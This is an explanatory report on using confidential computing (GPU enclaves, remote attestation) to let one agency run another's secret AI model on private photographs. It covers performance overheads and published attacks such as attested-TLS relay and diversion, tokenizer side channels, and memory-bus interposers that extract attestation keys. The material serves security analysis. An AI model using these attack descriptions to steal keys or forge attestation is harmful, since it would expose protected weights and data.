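The host never has the weights, the photograph or the answer in readable form. It can still see when B sends a query, how large the message is and how long the GPU works on it. A receives no information about the query unless the approved software sends A a log.

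B has to make sure that step 5 encrypts the photograph all the way to the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler version in which the host's ordinary web server decrypts the query and passes it on. That version still protects A's weights, but the host can read everything B sends.

The steps are the same if B owns the machine. NVIDIA has published a reference design for running a vendor's secret model on a customer's own hardware, and IT-Online reports that Google is bringing its Gemini models to customers' premises with NVIDIA's confidential computing. B could then keep its photographs on its own premises, but A would have to accept that B has physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* adds that the host also faces a risk, because the software it can't inspect might be malicious.

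### Where the slowdown comes from

The protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300, a recent Blackwell chip, and got 99.8% of the normal speed in confidential mode. The delays come from moving data and commands between chips.

Asad and Grunseid separated two sources of delay on a server with eight B200s, a slightly older Blackwell chip. They ran each test with and without protection, using the same machine, disks and GPUs.

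The first source of delay is the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. A model needs many small operations to produce each token, and the main processor normally starts them one at a time. Starting one took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, sent about 185 commands per step, so the extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by about that much, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds.

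Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it with a single command. In a test program with 181 operations per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the main processor sent every command separately, but only 4% longer when it replayed a recording. The 12-microsecond figure is a minimum and, over 181 commands, would account for only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that protection added when the processor sent them separately.

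Model-serving programs usually copy each new token back to the main processor while preparing the next step. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy, which leaves the GPU idle. On one GPU, the standard version of SGLang, a serving program, lost 34–39% of its throughput (tokens per second across all requests) with a model of eight billion weights. Moving the copy to a separate thread, so that the main program no longer waits for it, cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

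The second source of delay is traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute this delay to encryption on the links, which reduced bandwidth by 10–18%. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% throughput when they split it across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four, where fewer GPUs had to exchange results.

Faster encryption might not remove most of this delay, because encryption may not be its main cause. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links. They suspect that NVIDIA's firmware does extra preparation for every exchange.

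### Measured overheads

Four other sets of measurements help show how far the 1–3% figure generalizes. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own tests. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a Hopper chip rented from Google's cloud. Schambach and colleagues tested another Hopper chip, the H200, and Verma and Drean tested both generations. Every test in the table used Intel TDX on the main processor, so the table has no figures for AMD's or Arm's equivalents.

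| Study | GPUs | Model and serving software | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, modified SGLang | 1.5% or about 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% less throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, modified SGLang | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, standard vLLM | 13–26% less throughput |
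| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | 49–118% longer per token |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15.0% and 17.5% less throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 35–74% longer per token |

Some of these figures differ from the studies' headline numbers because the studies calculate percentages differently. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the protected speed. Relative to the normal speed, which most of the other studies use, the gaps are 15.0% and 17.5%. Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64. They probably divided by the protected speed too, because taking 35% longer per token reduces throughput by about 26%, not 35%. Almost all of that overhead came from the confidential virtual machine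 and GPU, and EnclaveX's own layer added nothing measurable.

The software seems to matter more than the size of the model. The smallest slowdowns come from large models on programs that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode, and the largest from standard or older programs. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed on one model by changing a single scheduling option. The hardware also matters, because a faster GPU spends less time on calculations, so delays between chips make up a larger share of the total time. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the same kind of workload lost about 10% of its speed on a cheaper Blackwell card and 26% on a B300.

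Many of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the chips, Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential inference, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. The low figures therefore call for caution, although Tinfoil also published the highest figure in the table. NVIDIA's results are broadly in line with Asad and Grunseid's, but both depend on the modified software, and a customer who installs a standard version will probably lose more performance. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15–25% spare capacity on a single H100 and then testing the actual workload. Their larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without protection.

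The loss also depends on the length of the answers. With 32 simultaneous requests on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. An aircraft count is only a few tokens long, so the loss for a large general-purpose model split across eight GPUs could be near the top of this range.

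A specialized aircraft counter would probably fit on one GPU and avoid the exchanges. It would still have to move the photograph through the bounce buffer, where Yin and Wang measured about 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55. A 100-megabyte photograph would take 9 milliseconds instead of 2, a difference B's analysts wouldn't notice.

### Do the largest models fit?

In May 2026, the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verifying AI development. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It cites a talk on the problem by Amean Asad, who co-wrote the Blackwell benchmark.

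The memory figures support this for the machines then in use. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory per B200, or about 1.5 terabytes for a server with eight. Yin and Wang's figure for the B300 works out to about 2.3 terabytes per server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion weights. Three trillion weights need 6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 3 terabytes at one byte each, so neither version fits on either server. Compressed to half a byte each, they would need 1.5 terabytes and fit on the B300 server, leaving some room for the queries being processed.

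But the claim is too broad if "frontier" includes every model near the top, because Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion weights, on a single protected server. Loading a large model into the GPUs can be slow, but better software can speed it up. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with the default program and 8.4 seconds with one they had written for confidential mode.

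Splitting a larger model across several servers is harder. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the main processor of each server, passing through a bounce buffer at each end. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two protected GPUs in the same server, but only about 11 between a GPU and its main processor. Neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured a model split across servers, but at these speeds it would probably be very slow. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area. In June 2026, the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

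The same obstacle applies to the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Protected training works within one server, but it is slower. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–24% longer with protection, and Verma and Drean found that training throughput fell by 18–32%.

NVIDIA's newest chip generation, Rubin, removes much of the size limit. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, as a single protected area that includes the links between the chips. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory for the rack, so a 6-terabyte model would fill less than a third of it. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start selling the rack in the second half of 2026.

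In theory, then, the workshop's objection no longer applies to running a model of several terabytes, if A and B can get such a rack. NVIDIA promises nearly the same speed as without protection, but the independent measurements in the table include nothing newer than Blackwell. A model or training run that needs several racks would still have to send data between them over a network, and the protected area NVIDIA describes covers only one rack.

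## How can a distant party check what the enclave is running?

Before A releases the key to its weights or B sends a photograph, each agency has to know what software is running on a machine it may never see. The host may lie about this, so A and B rely on the processor's signed reports, which they can check from anywhere. This process is called remote attestation.

### From start-up to signed report

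Meta has published a detailed account of a working system. WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI models in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that the models can summarize encrypted messages without Meta reading them. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, a connection involves roughly these steps:

1. When the confidential virtual machine starts, a security processor on the AMD chip hashes the first software to load. This includes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's start-up options. The resulting hash is the measurement.
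2. Each layer then checks the next. The start-up software holds the expected hash of the rest of the operating system. The operating system checks the hashes of the AI software, and compares a separate signed report from the GPU with values that NVIDIA publishes.
3. A user's phone connects and sends a *nonce*, a random number for this connection only.
4. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, the firmware version, and hashes that cover the enclave's public key, the nonce and the evidence about the AI software.
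5. The phone follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key of this particular chip. The WhatsApp app already contains AMD's public root key, so the host can't substitute its own.
6. The phone compares the report with its nonce and with the expected values, including the oldest firmware version it will accept. If anything fails to match, it sends no messages.

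Other systems keep a running hash. Each time a component loads, the hardware updates the measurement M:

M_new = hash(M_old, hash(component))

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads late can't erase the evidence of what loaded before it.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Private Processing originally had no nonce, which Trail of Bits discovered when it audited the system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and shown the same report to every user who connected.

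Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) write that attestation lets the owner of a program verify its *initial* state. If an attacker exploits a bug in the kernel an hour after start-up, the measurement stays the same. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly, which should limit how long an intruder can stay.

### Releasing the key to the weights

A's key server releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's reports. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes such a server for companies that license models to customers. The server itself runs in an enclave and applies the model owner's rule about which software may have the key. The server withholds the key even from the approved program if someone starts it with different options.

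Confidential AI ran into a problem because one report covers a whole machine, which may run several programs. All of them would present the same measurement, so any could have fetched another's secrets. The company had to give each program its own identity, and couldn't get it from the software that manages the machines, which it treats as hostile. A and B could avoid the problem by running only one program in their virtual machine.

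The two agencies need to check different things:

| | A, before releasing the key | B, before sending a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips are genuine and have current firmware | The same |
| Program | It can't export the weights, and it returns only the agreed kinds of answer | It can't store the photograph or send it to A or the host |
| Weights | A supplied them | Their hash matches the model that the agencies agreed on |
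| Encryption | Only this enclave can open the message containing the key | Only this enclave can open the photograph |

B can't rely on A's check, because A might accept a program that sends it copies of B's photographs, and A's key server would then approve that program.

The hardware takes its measurement at start-up, before the weights arrive, so the approved program has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. B can then confirm that A hasn't swapped the model, without seeing the weights. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme, such as one that doesn't fix the order of the weights, could give two very different models the same hash.

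In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) describes how a program obtains the key to a model's weights. The program requests a single-use challenge from a key server and returns an attestation that covers the challenge, the program's measurement and a public key for receiving the decryption key. The model's owner can also require a report from the GPU. If the signatures, certificates and dates are valid, the key server encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it.

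The owner can also withdraw access later. Presumably this only stops future releases, unless the approved program keeps checking whether access has been withdrawn and deletes its copy of the weights if so.

OPAQUE says that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds, but its public demonstration runs the key server and the program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic reports and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 automated checks all pass, but they test the software's logic against synthetic certificates and do not check the GPU's signatures. A would have to repeat the test on the machine it plans to use. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it, which researchers have done with physical attacks.

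### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the enclave loaded a particular file. The hash would still match even if that file contained a line that sends every photograph to A, so someone B trusts has to read the source code.

But the enclave runs a compiled program, which people can't easily read, and B needs to know that it came from the code its reviewers approved. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. The developers have to specify the exact version of every tool and library and remove anything that varies between machines. A and B can then each compile the program on their own computers and compare its hash with the one in the report, without trusting each other's compiler.

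Reproducible builds are difficult to achieve. Gloria Z writes that full reproducibility is not yet normal practice, and Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but still had difficulty achieving it. Smaller programs are easier to reproduce. Pogorelec reports OPAQUE's statement that two independent builds of its software kit matched across 5,948 files. Alternatively, an outside service such as GitHub Actions can compile the code and sign a statement of what it did, but then everyone has to trust that service.

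*Transparency logs* address the risk that the host might run the reviewed program for most users and an altered one for a few. The developer enters the hash of every release in a list that others can inspect, and the user's software connects only to programs whose hashes are on the list. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way, according to Unmitigated Risk. A developer can still publish a malicious version, but the log leaves a record for reviewers to find.

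Cloudflare, an outside company, runs Meta's log and signs each entry. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list and doesn't use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that helps outsiders detect whether anyone has altered or removed an old entry. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare to keep the record intact. Meta makes the programs available to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

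Updates make review harder. Meta releases a new base system about once a week to include the latest kernel fixes. If B insisted on reviewing every release from A, it would need a permanent team, and any delay would leave known flaws unpatched. The agencies probably wouldn't want a public log, but each could keep a copy of a private one.

### Settings that the measurement misses

A program that both agencies have reviewed can still behave differently if the host controls something it reads after the measurement. Trail of Bits found several examples in Private Processing. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity, from twelve weeks of work.

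One flaw in Meta's Private Processing involved environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The system loaded a file of them after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious Meta employee could have used a variable called LD_PRELOAD to load extra code, which might have copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation report would still have been valid. Meta now limits which characters these settings may contain and checks for dangerous ones.

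Another involved the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, which the measurement also left out. The host could have listed a fake device and given it access to the enclave's memory. Meta's new start-up software verifies the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

The auditors also found that the app accepted the firmware version in the report without checking it. An attacker running old firmware with known security holes could have claimed to run the new version. The app now takes the version from the chip's certificate, which AMD signs.

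Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partially. It left the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits concludes that the problems came from how Meta built the system, not from enclaves themselves, but it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. The remedy is to measure every setting that matters, treat all other input as hostile, and test what happens when the host supplies bad data. A and B should be able to do this more thoroughly than Meta, because an aircraft counter needs far fewer settings than a service for WhatsApp's users.

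### A genuine report on the wrong connection

B must also check that its connection leads to the enclave described in the report. Most internet connections use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a shared secret for deriving encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to the handshake.

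*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports *diversion attacks* on two versions of attested TLS, one from Intel and one a draft internet standard. Both send the attestation report in place of the server's ordinary certificate, so the client learns what software the server is running but not whose server it is. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the standards body IETF, explains that an attacker who has the attestation key of any one machine in the world can redirect a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine. If C extracted the key from a server in its own laboratory, it could sign a false report and receive B's photographs there.

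A *relay attack* uses a genuine report. If the report covers the enclave's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, perhaps through a software flaw. The attack then works as follows:

1. B tries to connect to the enclave. The attacker intercepts the connection and passes B's nonce to the real enclave.
2. The enclave returns a genuine, fresh report.
3. The attacker forwards the report to B and uses the stolen private key to sign the handshake.
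4. B finds the report in order and sends its photograph, encrypted with keys that it has just agreed on with the attacker.

An attacker who can steal that key has already partly broken into the enclave. But the key only signs the handshake and can't decrypt the photograph by itself, so the relay makes the theft much more damaging.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Only three of the methods tied the report to the shared secret. None of the seven tied it to the keys that encrypt the actual data, and all of them allowed relay attacks. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, explains that the enclave produces its report before those keys exist.

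The researchers name five affected projects and list how each responded:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and published advisories in March and August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code | Maintainers declared it vulnerable and archived it in July |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July and moved attestation to after the handshake in September |
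| Meta's Private Processing | No acknowledgment listed |

Meta's October white paper still describes a report that the enclave produces during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues list Meta as tying the report to the connection only through the nonce, but the white paper states that the report also covers the enclave's public key. Covering the key probably doesn't make the design secure. Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to an IETF mailing list, that every design the team analyzed fails if the server's private key leaks. However, Meta's enclaves create a new key for each request, so an attacker would have to steal it very quickly. Sardar adds that Trail of Bits missed the relay attack because its audit didn't use the kind of mathematical models that the team used.

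The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in the public CVE database. Sardar and colleagues note that this is higher than the scores for several attacks on the chips themselves, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is a little unfair, because two of the physical attacks in their list have no score.

The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardize attested TLS. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. The original draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed successor that keeps attestation in the handshake and allows another round afterwards. It was still being revised in August. Sardar and colleagues consider it vulnerable too,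 because it doesn't derive the link between the attestation and the connection from a shared secret.

They favor a rival IETF draft in which the enclave attests only after the handshake, when the data keys exist and it can tie the report to those keys. Sardar helped write that draft, so he has an interest in the outcome, but Trail of Bits independently recommends the same approach. Several IETF participants have also reproduced the attack. Both proposals were still drafts in September.

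Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells confidential computing software, objects to headlines claiming that confidential computing is broken. He argues that the hardware and the signed reports still work, and that only the link between the report and the connection failed. He recommends attesting the enclave first, then giving it a secret and using that secret to build the encrypted connection. A machine that never passed the check would lack the secret and couldn't connect. This should work against relay attacks as long as the secret stays in the enclave, but an attacker with a stolen attestation key could pass the check and receive the secret.

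Other proposals try to fill that gap. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organization owns the machine, on the reasoning that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine open to physical attack. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing existing applications. Its developers tested it on processors from Hygon, a Chinese company.

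A and B have a simpler option, because they need only one machine. They can record the identity of its chips when they set it up and reject reports from any others, so a key that C extracts from a different server is useless. If they distrust the host, they would have to get those identities another way, perhaps by sending their own staff to read them from the machine.

### Who holds the chip maker's keys

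All these checks depend on the chip maker's signing keys. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. Suppose an intelligence service stole AMD's root key or forced the company to use it. The service could forge a report that A's approved program was running, with the right nonce and the service's own public key. A's key server would accept the report and send the service the key to the weights.

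Recording the chip's identity also helps here, if the agencies record its public key and not just its serial number. This would stop a forger who can only certify new keys, but not one who has a copy of the chip's own key. A chip maker could have such a copy, because chip makers generate the secrets that they build into their chips. The agencies would also have to record a new key after every firmware update, because AMD derives the key partly from the firmware version.

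Gloria Z also suggests making the check depend on more keys. A's key server could require reports from both the AMD processor and the NVIDIA GPU and verify them itself. In Meta's design, software in the virtual machine checks the GPU, so someone who forged the AMD report could falsely claim that the GPU had passed. If A verified both reports, a forger would need keys from two companies. Both companies are American, though, so one government might be able to compel them both.

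A *physically unclonable function* derives a chip's secret key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the maker doesn't have to generate the key and nobody has to store a copy. Somebody still has to certify that the key belongs to a real chip, and a dishonest certifier could vouch for a fake. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan let outsiders inspect the circuits, but Gloria Z notes that manufacturing is still hard to inspect.

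Van Lare reports Sardar's view that users of confidential computing have to trust the hardware manufacturer anyway. A spokesperson for Germany's federal cybersecurity office, quoted by Sardar and colleagues, said that confidential computing alone can't meet the requirements for digital sovereignty, partly because users still depend on outside services to manage identities and keys. A and B could run those services themselves, but they would still need the chip maker to certify its chips.

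## What breaks enclaves, and what does it cost?

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its secrets. The relay attacks on attested TLS misdirected the connection without compromising the chip, but other attacks extract data or signing keys from the enclave itself. These extraction attacks differ most in the access they require. Some attackers only have to run a program on the same machine, while others have to control its operating system or open its case.

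### Another customer's program

Cloud companies often rent parts of one machine to several customers, so a stranger's program may share physical components with an enclave even though it can't read the enclave's memory. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighboring rows. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attack called GPUThor works on NVIDIA's workstation GPUs despite error correction, the defense NVIDIA had recommended for a year. A flipped bit in A's weights could make the model miscount bombers even if nobody had read any secret data.

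A and B can stop most attackers of this type by renting the whole machine, so that no stranger's program runs on it, but the host remains a possible attacker.

### A host that controls the operating system

The host can learn a lot about secret data without decrypting it by using *side channels*, which are indirect signals such as the time an operation takes. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used side channels to recover what users had typed to language models running inside Intel TDX. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and looks up a number for each one in a table. The table is in encrypted memory, but the host manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the enclave, so it can detect which parts of the table the tokenizer reads. The table's layout is public, so the sequence of lookups reveals the text. Protecting the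 GPU doesn't prevent this, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor.

The attack worked on three generations of Intel server chips. Software can block it by reading the table in the same pattern whatever the text contains. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that does this for Llama 3.2's 128,000-token vocabulary, with what they call an acceptable slowdown. They note that Intel excludes such side channels from its security guarantees for TDX, which leaves software developers to block them. B sends photographs, which may never pass through a tokenizer, but code that decompresses an image can also read memory in a pattern that depends on the picture. The agencies would have to check for this when they review the program.

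Other attacks exploit mistakes in the chip's design or firmware. AMD's processors keep a table of which memory belongs to which virtual machine, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to interfere with its setup during start-up. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes two such attacks, RMPocalypse (2025) and Fabricked (2026). *Mior* (2026) presents another, in which a malicious host redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the host controls, so the start-up checks pass although the real protections were never switched on. The host can then read and change the enclave's memory, or forge valid attestation reports, without touching the hardware.

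The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered Mior in November together with Skyfall, a second attack on AMD's chips. Skyfall lets privileged software recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. According to *SKYFALL*, the attack works partly because AMD's fixes for a related set of flaws had gaps.

Chip makers can fix many such mistakes with new firmware or microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor), and A's key server can then refuse any machine without the update. But fixes take time. Shen and Qin reported a flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. An intelligence service that had already found the same flaw on its own could have used it before the report and throughout those four months.

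Some mistakes are permanent. AMD ties each chip's signing key to the firmware version, so that someone who breaks into old firmware can't sign as if the chip were running the new one. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root value and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root value

sᵢ₋₁ = hash(sᵢ)

Firmware version i receives sᵢ. It can compute the values for older versions by hashing sᵢ further, but can't reverse the hash to get the values for newer ones. Anyone who has the root value can compute the values for every version.

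Shen and Qin extracted the root value from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. With that value, a host could forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw is in start-up code built permanently into the chip. The simplest response for A and B is to reject Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

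### Opening the case

An *interposer* is a small device that fits between a server's memory module and its slot on the circuit board, where it can record or alter the data passing between the processor and the memory. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on an enclave's memory traffic using equipment they priced at about $170,000 (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Later researchers showed that this was a large overestimate, and four attacks published since September 2025 cost far less.

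| Attack | Published | Memory type | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX; also affects AMD SEV |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key that works for SGX and TDX; extracted other signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
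| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | "Low-cost" | Forged Intel TDX reports; also interfered with AMD SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. The host can then reach the enclave's data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observes memory traffic without changing it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a device that anyone could build from second-hand electronics. Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers might still have been safe.

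In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 chips. Intel's notice about the attack, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6. The attacker needs control of the operating system and access to the memory slots, both of which a hostile host has.

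Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestation keys by watching the processor sign a single report. The machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust rating. Anyone with this key can sign a report for any software on any computer, even without an enclave, and Intel's verification will accept it. *TEE Anchor* notes that the attack could reach the key because Intel's systems hold such keys in main memory. On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the data from a device attached to the memory wires.

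### Why the GPU's report doesn't help

An NVIDIA GPU's signed report shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, but not which computer it is in. The confidential virtual machine on the main processor is supposed to confirm that it is using that GPU. An attacker who can forge the virtual machine's report can present a genuine GPU report from a different computer and run the model without any protection. Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, without breaking into a GPU, and both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation.

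For A, this means that a host with one stolen Intel key could ask for the weights, pass every check and receive them on an ordinary machine. Having the key server verify the GPU's report itself doesn't solve the problem, because the borrowed report is genuine and the attacker doesn't need to steal an NVIDIA key as well. A would have to record the identity of the particular GPU as well as the processor, and keep both out of the attacker's hands.

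### Encryption that repeats itself

The interposer attacks exploit a design decision that Intel and AMD made for speed and capacity. Their server processors encrypt each block of memory with a formula of the form

ciphertext = Encrypt(key, address, data)

If the enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same both times, which is called deterministic encryption. Someone who intercepts the encrypted data can't decrypt it but can notice repetitions and gradually match them to known values. If a program reads different values depending on a secret key, the pattern of repetitions can reveal the key.

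The formula also doesn't include time, so the processor can't tell whether a block is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a device that makes the memory discard new data without alerting the processor. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. The attack switched a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode and forged its attestation reports, without needing a bug in the victim's software. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's circuit board is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

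The first version of Intel's SGX, for personal computers, varied the encryption on every write and could detect replayed data. But Chuang and colleagues report that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and that Intel gave up these protections in its server chips to reach a terabyte. Detecting replayed data requires a version number for every block of memory. With an 8-byte number for each 64-byte block, a terabyte of memory needs 125 gigabytes of version numbers, far too much to fit inside the processor. They would have to be stored in ordinary memory and protected against replay themselves, and every read would take extra steps.

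Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors through microcode, so a software update can't restore the old design. Intel (2025) recommends an optional integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode is available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 chips, but it probably doesn't stop DDRop, because the old data would still have a valid integrity tag from when the processor wrote it.

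One stopgap is to change the software so that encrypted blocks no longer repeat. An article quoted under Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the researchers suggest adding a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory needed for the protected data. It might be practical for keys and B's photograph, but it wouldn't prevent replay.

### "Out of scope"

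Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It says it disclosed this in 2021, and it declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

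Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." It is a little unfair to accuse the companies of breaking a promise, because they documented the limits of their protection against physical access. But Schneier is right about what customers expect, since enclaves are sold as a way to avoid trusting the host, and the host has physical access to the machines.

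Excluding physical attacks is tolerable for a customer of a large cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google data centers with armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. The engineer estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, and an article that Schneier quotes says three minutes, so a single dishonest technician might manage it. But the technician would have to bring in the equipment, install it and collect the data, which is hard to do unnoticed.

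A government can use quieter methods, such as secret legal orders. The Ritual engineer points to national security letters, which demand records; the US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. These letters legally cover only certain customer records, so the engineer probably overstates what they could obtain, but other secret orders reach further. A cloud company under such an order could attack through software. On Google's cloud, for example, the engineer found no signed reference values for the hardware tables that the host supplies, and a malicious host can use such tables to run code inside a confidential virtual machine. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the review, sees the technology's real purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive."

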